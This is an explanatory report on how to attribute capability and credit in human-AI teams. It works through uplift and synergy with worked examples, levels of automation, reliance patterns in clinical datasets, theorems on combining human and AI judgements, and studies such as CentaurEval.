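# Attributing capability in joint human-AI teams and modelling such teams as multi-agent systems

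## Human-AI teams, and what it means to say they can do something

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose actions jointly determine a result. Examples include a doctor reading scans with a diagnostic program and a programmer building software with a coding assistant. Attributing capability in such a team means working out what its members can achieve together, how that compares with what each could achieve alone, and how much credit each should get for a joint result. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have worked on parts of this problem for decades. Researchers on multi-agent systems, who model several decision-makers acting in one environment, face it whenever one of those decision-makers is a person. It also arises in testing AI models, whenever someone will use the model rather than leave it to run alone.

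### Teams, tools and supervised machines

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, written mainly with military work in mind, starts from a definition by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues. They define a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. The members need not all be human, but an AI member must work interdependently with the others and have some autonomy in how it does its part.

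A tool fails that test. An infantry soldier, to take one of the committee's examples, may rely heavily on a map, but the map does nothing that depends on the soldier. It improves the soldier's performance, perhaps greatly, without taking any action of its own.

In a supervised system, the machine acts while a person sets the goals, watches whether the work is proceeding normally, and steps in when it is not. Engineers call this supervisory control. For example, a driver on a motorway supervises the car when cruise control and lane-keeping are on. A fully automated agent acts on each case without human involvement, as when a mail provider's spam filter discards a message before the addressee sees it.

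A researcher writing a literature review with an AI assistant that finds and summarises papers forms a team with it in the ordinary sense. The researcher's questions shape what the assistant retrieves, the retrieved papers shape the next question, and the finished review depends on both. In *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) presented 50 researchers in the field with this case and three others: a warehouse crew with robots, a viewer with Netflix's recommendations, and a shepherd with dogs. Small groups discussed how well a standard questionnaire about human teams fitted each case, and then each participant answered alone. Participants thought that clear membership, interdependence, competence and shared norms mattered for human-AI teams too, but that coaching, rewards and recognition applied poorly. These are specialists'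 opinions, and the study did not measure how any of the teams performed, but they suggest which parts of the team idea still apply when one member is a machine.

The border between teaming and supervision is blurry. The National Academies committee lists supervision among the ways to combine people and AI into a team, and a driver and a lane-keeping system jointly determine where the car goes, at least where the driver's attention could change what happens. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition of "agent". In the definitions they quote, OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. They also cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and so did not know whether they were supervising it.

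Some researchers would define "team" much more narrowly. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, have in mind agents that plan, explain themselves, revise their work and coordinate with people throughout a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the metaphor altogether, as the National Academies committee reports. He argues that designers cannot deliver a perfect teammate and that users who expect one will be misled, so he prefers to speak of "supertools" or "active appliances" that plainly serve the person in charge. The committee concedes that current systems fall well short of good teammates, but it keeps the word because it directs attention to coordination, and points out that soldiers have long worked with animals. Calling a dog or a drone part of a rescue team does not imply that it searches as a person would or has equal authority.

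The outcome of this argument matters little for measuring capability. A person and a supertool may still produce a result that neither would have produced alone, and someone still has to assess its quality. The broad definition, joint determination of a result, is enough for that.

### Capability as a rate

Capability is how reliably an agent or team achieves a stated result on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Saying that a team "can" find fractures on X-rays leaves open which fractures it finds, how often it finds them, on images of what quality, and in how much time.

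The success rate matters most, because a single good performance is weak evidence of how often a team succeeds. Suppose a team succeeds on one attempt in five. If it makes ten independent attempts and publishes the best, it has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having a genuine success to show, although its success rate is still 20 per cent.

The stated result matters nearly as much. Lassiter and Bent describe a common score for robots and software agents that navigate through buildings. The score is an average over many episodes, in which a failed episode counts as zero and a successful one counts as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. An agent that always arrives, but by routes twice as long as necessary, has a success rate of 100 per cent and a score of 50 per cent. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures only whether the agent arrives, while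 the second also measures how direct its route is. Conditions matter too. Lassiter and Bent cite a claim from work on spatial tasks that agents trained at one scale, such as surgical suturing, fail at another, such as city planning.

A team's capability depends on more conditions than an AI's alone, including who the person is, how much training they have had with the system, whether they form a view before seeing the machine's answer, and who makes the final decision. The National Academies committee doubts the usual assumption that a human-AI team will outperform either member alone. In its judgement, this happens only if people can predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time. None of these is a property of the AI by itself, so changing the screen layout or the time limit may change the team's capability even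 if the model stays the same.

### One hundred cases

An invented example makes the terms precise. A person and an AI system each face the same 100 cases, and each case has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Working separately, they do as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Human wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

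A solo score measures how well one member performs on the same tasks without the other. Suppose the human scores 80 and the AI scores 85. When they work together, with the person seeing the AI's answer and making the final decision, the team gets 88 right.

Uplift is the team's score minus the human's solo score, which here is 88 − 80 = 8. Some papers call a positive value human augmentation. Synergy, also called complementarity, means the team scores higher than its better member does alone. Here the better member is the AI, so the margin is 88 − 85 = 3.

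A team can easily show uplift without synergy. If the team had scored 84, uplift would still be 4, but the team would be one point below the AI working alone, so leaving the person out would have produced more correct answers. A person who copied the AI's answer every time would score 85, an uplift of 5, without exercising any judgement.

The two measures also respond differently to the choice of person. If the expert is replaced by a novice who scores 60 alone and 84 with the AI, uplift rises to 24, but the team still scores one point below the AI alone. A large uplift may therefore reflect a weak starting point more than a good partnership. Uplift is the relevant measure for someone asking what a novice could newly do with an AI system, while a hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist in the process needs to know about synergy and many factors other than accuracy.

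The table does not determine the team's score, which also depends on the person's reliance pattern, meaning which of the AI's answers they accept and which they overrule. Two people with identical solo records could therefore score 88 and 84 with the same AI. One way to lose points is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output over one's own correct judgement. In the table, this can happen only in the ten cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong. Following the AI in the five cases that both get wrong is not automation bias, because the person has no correct judgement to give up. Nor is deferring in the fifteen cases where only the AI is right, since this corrects the person's error.

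The counts here stand for long-run rates. In a real test of 100 cases, a margin of 3 would be weak evidence of synergy. Suppose the team went from 85 to 88 by getting right every case the AI got right, plus three more. The team and the AI would then differ on only three cases, and if they were equally accurate, all three differences would favour the team by chance one time in eight.

### What the team can do, who did it, and who answers for it

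The score of 88 answers only the first of these questions. People often read answers to the other two out of it.

Contribution is the part of a joint result that a stated rule assigns to one member. Uplift measures what the person gained by having the AI there, but it doesn't determine the AI's contribution, because either member would have got 70 of the cases right alone and the scores don't determine who gets credit for those. The National Academies committee says that a team's performance does not break down into individual performances. That goes a little too far if it means that no division is possible, because several rules for dividing a result exist, though they give different shares.

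A member's responsibility is the degree to which that member should answer for an outcome, given what they could have done and known. It can differ completely from their contribution. Suppose that in one of the ten cases in which only the human is right, the person suspects a fracture, but the AI's output is "no fracture". The person defers to the AI, and the patient goes home with a broken wrist. This counts as one of the team's twelve errors when assessing its capability. The AI's output contributed by tipping the decision, though the person made it. The person's responsibility depends on further facts, such as how much time and information they had. If they had ten minutes for each image and a record of the program's weaknesses, they had a fair chance to resist. If they had ten seconds, and a manager had assured them that the program was almost never wrong, a large part of the responsibility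 moves to the hospital.

A NATO working group that the committee cites drew up conditions for meaningful human control that fit this case well. The person needs freedom to choose, the power to affect what the system does, time to use that power, enough understanding of the situation, and some ability to predict the system's behaviour. The person who signs off on a decision may not meet these conditions.

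Lou and colleagues observe that an AI agent, unlike a human teammate, cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions, and the National Academies committee holds that people are legally and morally accountable for their own. If both are right, the humans in a team may bear most of the responsibility for results they contributed very little to. The team's score of 88 does not measure whether that is fair.

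### Levels of automation

In the arrangements described so far, the AI offers an answer and the person decides. The usual way to describe the many other possible arrangements goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* studied how a person at the surface could control a remote deep-sea vehicle with mechanical arms when a computer did part of the work. For example, in one experimental system of the time, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, start the routine, and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

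Their scale of automation has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the next few levels, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. Around the middle of the scale, it carries out its recommendation only if the person approves, then, at a higher level, unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top level it acts without regard to the person.

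A single scale of automation can't show how the work is divided, since a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gives each of these four functions its own level of automation. A scanner that automatically captures and enhances an image and marks a suspicious area, but leaves diagnosis and treatment to the doctor, is high on the first two functions and low on the last two. To choose the levels, a designer first considers the effects on the person, such as workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

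Levels describe who does which part of the work but don't measure how well it is done, so the team that scores 88 and the team that scores 84 can be at the same level. The National Academies committee adds that people have misread the levels as implying that the machine can gain control only if the person loses it. The levels' predictions are also in doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critique by the researcher Kaber that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. Regulators have nevertheless written their own levels into safety rules.

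### Why a machine does not simply take a person's place

A natural way to use any of these schemes is to list the functions in a job and assign each to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Human-factors researchers call the result a Fitts list or a MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The method assumes that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest of the person's job.

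*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument about what automation leaves for people to do. It discusses operators of chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from aircraft. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever is possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may give little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. They are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

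Monitoring an automated process and taking over when it fails are both harder than they sound. Even a motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill also decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner when the process is already going wrong. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came to the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who must take over within seconds has no time to do this.

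If the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging its decisions. Checking them also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse (negative uplift, in the terms used above), because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

In the 100-case example, suppose engineers let the AI handle 60 of the 70 cases that both members get right, and pass the other 40 to the person. Working alone, the person got 20 of those 40 right, so their accuracy falls from 80% to 50% before any skill has faded, because the cases they lost were easy ones. They also lose the practice those cases gave them.

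Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, turned this into a general case against allocation by substitution. They argue that dividing up "who does what" is a quantitative exercise, while the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines get along. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, make the same point by reconstructing the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty* as the crew experienced it. People usually promote automation as a way to reduce errors and workload and increase efficiency, but the grounding shows that its effects on the crew's work do not reduce to such quantities.

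How much this damages the levels approach is debatable. Parasuraman and colleagues also say that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and they put the human consequences first among their criteria. They differ from Bainbridge on whether a designer can foresee that change well enough to base the choice of level on it. Bainbridge's argument is mostly reasoning about industrial control rooms, supported by studies of the time. It gives good reason to expect the human's job to change, but does not estimate by how much.

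Even so, it affects how to read a solo score, because the human's 80 was measured at a particular time. If a year of working with the AI lowers the person's unaided score to 72 while the team still scores 88, uplift doubles from 8 to 16. But the team is no better than before, and synergy, measured against the AI's 85, is still 3.

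## When a team does better than both of its members

In the 100-case example, the team beat its better member by three cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how often real teams do this. It reviews 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better member alone.

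### What 106 experiments found

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart, whatever the task.

Pooled uplift was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect. Pooled synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), a small effect but clearly below zero. An organisation that cared only about the measured score would usually have done better to use the stronger member alone.

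Comparing a team with its higher-scoring member puts the team at a slight disadvantage when the two members are about equally good. The higher measured score is partly luck, so a team exactly as good as both members will tend to score slightly below it. That could explain some small losses, but hardly the large differences between kinds of experiment.

Synergy also differed by type of task, averaging −0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for creation tasks runs from −0.09 to 0.48 and is based on only 34 effect sizes. The evidence therefore shows that teams do better on creation tasks than on decisions, relative to their better member, but not whether they outperform that member on creation tasks.

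Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work splits naturally into parts, where the person supplies the idea and the AI fills in the routine details. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the job between the members in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

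Synergy also differed greatly depending on which member was stronger. It averaged 0.46 when the person was stronger and −0.54 when the AI was. One research group ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate each time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69 per cent, an uplift of 14 points but still four points worse than the AI alone. On classifying birds, people alone reached 81 per cent and the team reached 90 per cent, nine points better than its stronger member.

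Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement matters because people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although much research had focused on these features.

These figures are a historical baseline, because the search ended in June 2023 and few of the experiments could have used the conversational models that people work with today. The design also left out any task that one member cannot attempt alone, since there would be no solo score for that member to compare with the team's.

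### Whether people had time to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and it never told participants which answers were right. Under those conditions, participants can't find out how accurate the AI is, let alone which cases it gets wrong.

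Thirty cases may be too few for people to learn how well an AI system performs, even with feedback. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how an AI system or another person had scored on each set. Two thirds of the workers then saw the real scores. These workers' estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets (48 to 72 questions) and slowly after that.

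Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with outcome feedback, which gives the correct response after each case. Synergy averaged 0.12 in the conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without it. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.34, which doesn't exactly match the gap between the two averages because their model estimates it separately. The interval, from −0.01 to 0.69, just includes zero, so the result is suggestive at best.

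Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Explanations with feedback were associated with positive synergy (0.30), but that estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the gain is much less well established than the loss. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer as persuasive as a right one, and people need to see outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe.

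None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so those that provided it may also differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues added the other factors from the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time, and the effect kept the same direction each time, but they agree that only new experiments can establish the cause. They also warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. A radiologist who finds out months later, or never, whether a patient had a fracture may spend an entire career in the same position as the participants who received no feedback.

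### Eight ways a decision can go

An average g does not show where a team gained or lost points. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, trace this through reliance patterns. For each case, they record whether the human's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the three results in that order form one of eight patterns, from 000 to 111.

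In the 100-case example, only the person was right in ten cases and only the AI was right in fifteen. Suppose the team keeps the person's answer in six of the ten and adopts the AI's answer in twelve of the fifteen. The table shows the result, using Campagner and colleagues' names for the patterns.

| Pattern | Human first | AI | Final decision | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 5 |
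| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 3 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| 111 | right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 70 |

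The team is right in the patterns that end in 1, which gives 12 + 6 + 70 = 88. Any automation bias falls under pattern 100.

The conditions for synergy follow by subtraction. The team is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Patterns 011 and 111 appear in both lists and cancel. Writing P for the share of cases in a pattern, the team's margin over the AI is

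[P(101) − P(010)] − [P(110) − P(001)].

The same subtraction against the human, who is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, gives a margin of

[P(011) − P(100)] − [P(110) − P(001)].

Synergy means that both margins are above zero (Campagner and colleagues, Theorem 4). The first bracket in each line measures how well the team settles disagreements. The second measures what the team loses by abandoning answers that both members got right, minus what it gains by abandoning answers that both got wrong.

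In many teams, whenever the human and the AI give the same answer, the final decision is that answer. Campagner and colleagues call this property Agreement. Patterns 110 and 001 then never occur, so the second bracket is zero. Their Theorem 1 states that, given Agreement, a team has synergy if and only if it has both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. Human Correction means that P(101) exceeds P(010), so when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more than half the time. Algorithmic Correction means that P(011) exceeds P(100), so when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more than half the time.

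In the example, the person kept their own answer against the AI's nine times and was right six times, so the team scores 6 − 3 = 3 more than the AI. The person switched to the AI's answer sixteen times and was right to do so twelve times, so the team scores 12 − 4 = 8 more than the person would alone. A more stubborn person might keep the same six correct answers but switch in only eight of the fifteen cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. The team would then score 84, and its margin over the AI would be 6 − 7 = −1.

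If one member is stronger overall, the team only needs to be compared with that member, because a team that beats the stronger member also beats the weaker one. When the AI is stronger, whether the team beats both members therefore depends only on Human Correction, given Agreement.

The theorems are close to accounting identities. They hold for any set of yes-or-no decisions, but they can't predict whether a new team will have synergy, because checking their conditions takes the same records as checking the team's score. They are useful for diagnosing why a team falls short. Two teams may both score three points below the AI but need opposite remedies, because one team's doctors give up correct judgements and the other's ignore good advice.

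### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied this test to seven sets of medical decisions from earlier studies. In each, clinicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. Three datasets showed synergy: fractures on spinal X-rays, lesions in colorectal endoscopy, and the severity of ulcerative colitis (scored on the UCEIS scale). Algorithmic Correction held in all seven datasets, but Human Correction failed in the other four, which covered knee MRI, heart traces (ECG), and two endoscopy tasks (bleeding and inflammatory lesions).

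In the knee MRI data, the radiologists alone were right in 1,181 of 1,548 decisions (76 per cent), the simulated AI in 1,242 (80 per cent) and the team in 1,196 (77 per cent). When the radiologist and the AI disagreed and the final decision followed the radiologist, the radiologist was right 202 times and wrong 238 times. That is 46 per cent right, just short of the half that Human Correction needs. When the final decision followed the AI, the AI was right 46 times and wrong 21 times. The radiologists also overturned 11 answers on which both members had been right and only one on which both had been wrong. The team therefore made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone ((202 − 238) − (11 − 1) = −46), a loss of about three percentage points. It made 15 more than the radiologists alone ((46 − 21) − (11 − 1) = +15), a gain of one point.

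Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it, but their counts suggest a different explanation. The last two columns of this table, calculated from those counts, show how often clinicians kept a correct judgement when the AI was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong one when the AI was right.

| Dataset | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Kept own right answer | Took AI's right answer |
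|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colitis (UCEIS) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

In the four datasets without synergy, clinicians kept their correct judgements at least 85 per cent of the time. They did worse than the AI because they also kept most of their wrong ones. In the colorectal dataset, clinicians deferred to the AI far more often, even when they had been right, and the team did better than either member alone. A designer who took the dominance trap at face value might try to make clinicians more sceptical of the AI, which would probably have made the knee MRI team worse.

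The same habit of preferring one's own opinion may explain part of the meta-analysis's result. Suppose that people always keep 80 per cent of the right answers that only they have, and take up 40 per cent of those that only the AI has. If the human is stronger, with 15 such answers to the AI's 10, the team gains 12 right answers and loses 6 compared with the AI, and gains 4 and loses 3 compared with the human. It beats both, which is synergy. If the AI is stronger and the numbers are swapped, the team gains 8 and loses 9 compared with the AI, so it does worse than the AI alone. People behave identically in both cases, so this habit could produce the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found even if stronger people were no better at judging when to trust the machine.

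One weakness of the data is that five of the seven datasets used a simulated AI; only the X-ray and colorectal studies used a real system. Another is that all the studies gave clinicians a second look at the case along with the AI's answer, but none had a comparison group that looked twice without AI. Some of the improvement may therefore come from looking again.

The colitis dataset shows how much this could matter. The team was right 70 times more often than the clinicians had been at first. More than half of that, a net 37 decisions, came from clinicians changing an answer that the AI had marked wrong or right in the same way as they had. On a yes-or-no question, such changes can't come from following the AI's advice. (If the task really had more than two possible answers, the two members could have been wrong in different ways, and the yes-or-no framework would not fit it.)

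Some of the totals also do not match the descriptions of the studies. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee MRI scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the counts add up to 1,548. For the ECG study, 21 participants reading 20 traces would make 420 decisions, but the counts add up to 840, exactly twice as many. For the X-ray study, seven surgeons reading 12 images would make 84, but the counts add up to 288. Repeated readings might explain some of this. The colorectal total is only four short of the 10,584 decisions that 21 endoscopists would make on 504 clips. This dataset also used a real AI and showed a margin of about three points, so it is the best evidence of synergy among the seven, though it too lacks a control for the second look.

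### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

If people are bad at settling disagreements, a rule could settle them instead, for example by averaging the two members' probabilities or following the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in every setting.

Peng and colleagues assume that each member gives a probability for each case and that both members are calibrated. Among all the cases to which a calibrated member gives a probability of 60 per cent, the answer is "yes" in 60 per cent. A rule converts the two probabilities into a yes or a no, and the same probabilities always give the same answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if the team is never less accurate than its less accurate member, whatever the setting. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same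 member, and may depart from that member only when the other is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

A sensible rule can go wrong even when the team's members are calibrated, as an invented example shows. A doctor and an AI each judge 100 X-rays, with these results.

| X-rays | Doctor's probability of a fracture | AI's probability of a fracture | Actual fractures |
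|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 15% | 12 |
| 12 | 15% | 60% | 12 |
| 68 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 8 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability of a fracture in the same 100 X-rays. Both are calibrated: each gives 60 per cent for 20 X-rays, of which 12 show fractures, and 15 per cent for the other 80, of which 12 do. If each answers "fracture" when the estimate is above 50 per cent, each alone gets 80 right. They disagree on exactly the 24 X-rays that show fractures, and both give 60 per cent for the same 8 that don't. Averaging their estimates gives 37.5 per cent wherever they disagree, so the team answers "no fracture" and misses all 24. Following the more confident member produces the same answers, because 15 per cent is further from 50 than 60 is. Both rules also get the other 8 wrong, so the team scores 68, 12 fewer than either member alone.

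A different rule, answering "fracture" when the two members disagree and "no fracture" when they agree, would get all 100 right. Finding that rule requires records of both members' probabilities and the outcome for each case. The probabilities alone are not enough, because each member's calibration describes only that member.

Contrived cases are enough to prove the theorem, which rules out a guarantee but doesn't imply that combination usually fails. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Peng and colleagues identify independence as one of two conditions that make combination work elsewhere. Condorcet's theorem, for instance, says that a majority of independent, better-than-chance jurors is more accurate than any one of them. Because no one can generally ensure that a person and an AI err independently,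 Peng and colleagues put more hope in the other condition, learning from past cases when to trust each member. Outcome feedback gives a person that kind of information.

The theorem covers any fixed rule applied to case-by-case probabilities. Campagner and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as covering rules that depend only on the members' overall accuracy. It does not cover a decision-maker with further information, such as a doctor who looks at the image again, so it is consistent with the synergy in Campagner and colleagues' clinical data.

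In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved conditions under which complementarity is impossible for simple human-algorithm systems, and gave examples where it is achievable. They analyse linear rules, which weight the two members' contributions. If the team's error rate on each kind of case is a weighted average of its members' rates, the team can't beat the better member on any one kind of case. If the AI is also better on every kind, the team can't beat it overall.

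Synergy is possible when each member is better at something. Suppose a team sees equal numbers of simple and complex fractures. The human errs on 10 per cent of the simple ones and 30 per cent of the complex ones, while the AI errs on 30 per cent of the simple ones and 10 per cent of the complex ones. Each has an overall error rate of 20 per cent, and so does the team if it always weights them equally. If it instead gives the better member three quarters of the weight on each kind of fracture, its error rate falls to 15 per cent. The team can do this only if it knows which member is better at each kind.

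Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that it is hard to tell from confidence scores when to use the AI's answer and when to use a person's. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions about general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. The AI alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, against 49.9 per cent for a majority vote of the people. The best method of choosing between human and AI answers by confidence, with thresholds tuned on earlier items, scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI alone.

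The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9 per cent of items, so perfect routing could have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The actual routing achieved almost none of this gain because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the items where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. With 122 test items, that 0.6-point difference is less than one item. Xu and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, with no significant gain where the AI was wrong.

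### Working with AI as a separate ability

People with the same solo score may differ greatly in how much an AI system helps them. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure this using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI assistance. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each problem's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It allows a fair comparison between someone who solved six hard problems and someone who solved six easy ones.

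In the simplest such model, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). Riedl and Weidmann give each person one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ. In a simplified example, two people both have a θ of 0 and face a problem of difficulty 0. Because their ability equals the difficulty, each has a 50 per cent chance of solving it alone. If one has a κ of 1 and the other a κ of 2, working with the AI raises their chances to 73 and 88 per cent, gains of 23 and 38 percentage points.

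Whether κ is distinct from θ has to be tested, since people who are good alone might be good with AI to the same degree. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports such a test from Riedl and Weidmann's work. Treating the two abilities as distinct improved the model's expected accuracy on new answers by 50.9 units on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 10.2. A difference of five standard errors is strong evidence that one ability is not enough to describe these participants.

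Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and that the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B still raised it by 23. Both figures compare the team with the person alone, so they measure uplift as this report uses the term, although the paper's title calls the effect synergy. People with low solo ability gained the most, but those with high solo ability still had the best final scores.

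The people who worked best with AI tended to score well on theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else knows and believes. Theory of mind did not predict how well they worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann think such people are better at judging what information the AI lacks and providing it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that access to AI gave no benefit to people with a theory-of-mind score of zero. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval, from −0.84 to 0.70, is too wide to exclude a sizeable benefit or harm. The same paper criticises studies that compare a team only with a person alone, because that comparison can't show whether the person and the AI combined their abilities or the AI replaced the person's effort. This is part of the problem of dividing credit for a joint result.

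In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence*, Ming (2026) similarly reports that perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity mattered more than cognitive ability or the model's benchmark scores. Ming calls the finding preliminary and is preparing a replication. If such results hold up, a hospital could not choose its best human-AI team by pairing the radiologist and the program with the highest solo scores.

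*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* describes 1,482 sessions in which AI agents worked on data-analysis tasks with simulated human collaborators. Adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their contributions. Because the collaborators were simulated, the results are better evidence about how programs coordinate than about how people would behave.

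### Tasks built to need both members

Most of the experiments so far used tasks that either member could do alone. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, ICML, 2026) instead uses programming tasks designed to be hard for either member alone. The name comes from "centaur evaluation", another term for a team test.

They started with ordinary algorithmic problems and added two kinds of difficulty. To make the AI fail, they left requirements vague, put essential information in diagrams, supplied old code with little documentation, or hid constraints in business rules. To make unaided work slow for people, they added repetitive code and unfamiliar programming interfaces, and set a 60-minute limit. They produced 45 templates covering software development, machine learning and data science at three levels of difficulty. An automated system could use these templates to generate many versions of each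 task.

Luo and colleagues then discarded templates that AI models could solve. They kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, passed at most one of 20 versions. In a further check, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could each pass no more than one of ten. The AI's solo score on the final tasks is therefore low because of how the tasks were selected.

The human participants were 45 students and recent graduates, all East Asian and all regular users of coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running Claude Sonnet 4, for a total of 90 attempts in each condition. The AI alone attempted 450 fixed versions of the tasks. An attempt passed only if the program passed every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory use.

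| Condition | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| AI with a researcher fixing procedural failures only | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% |
| Human alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Human with AI | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

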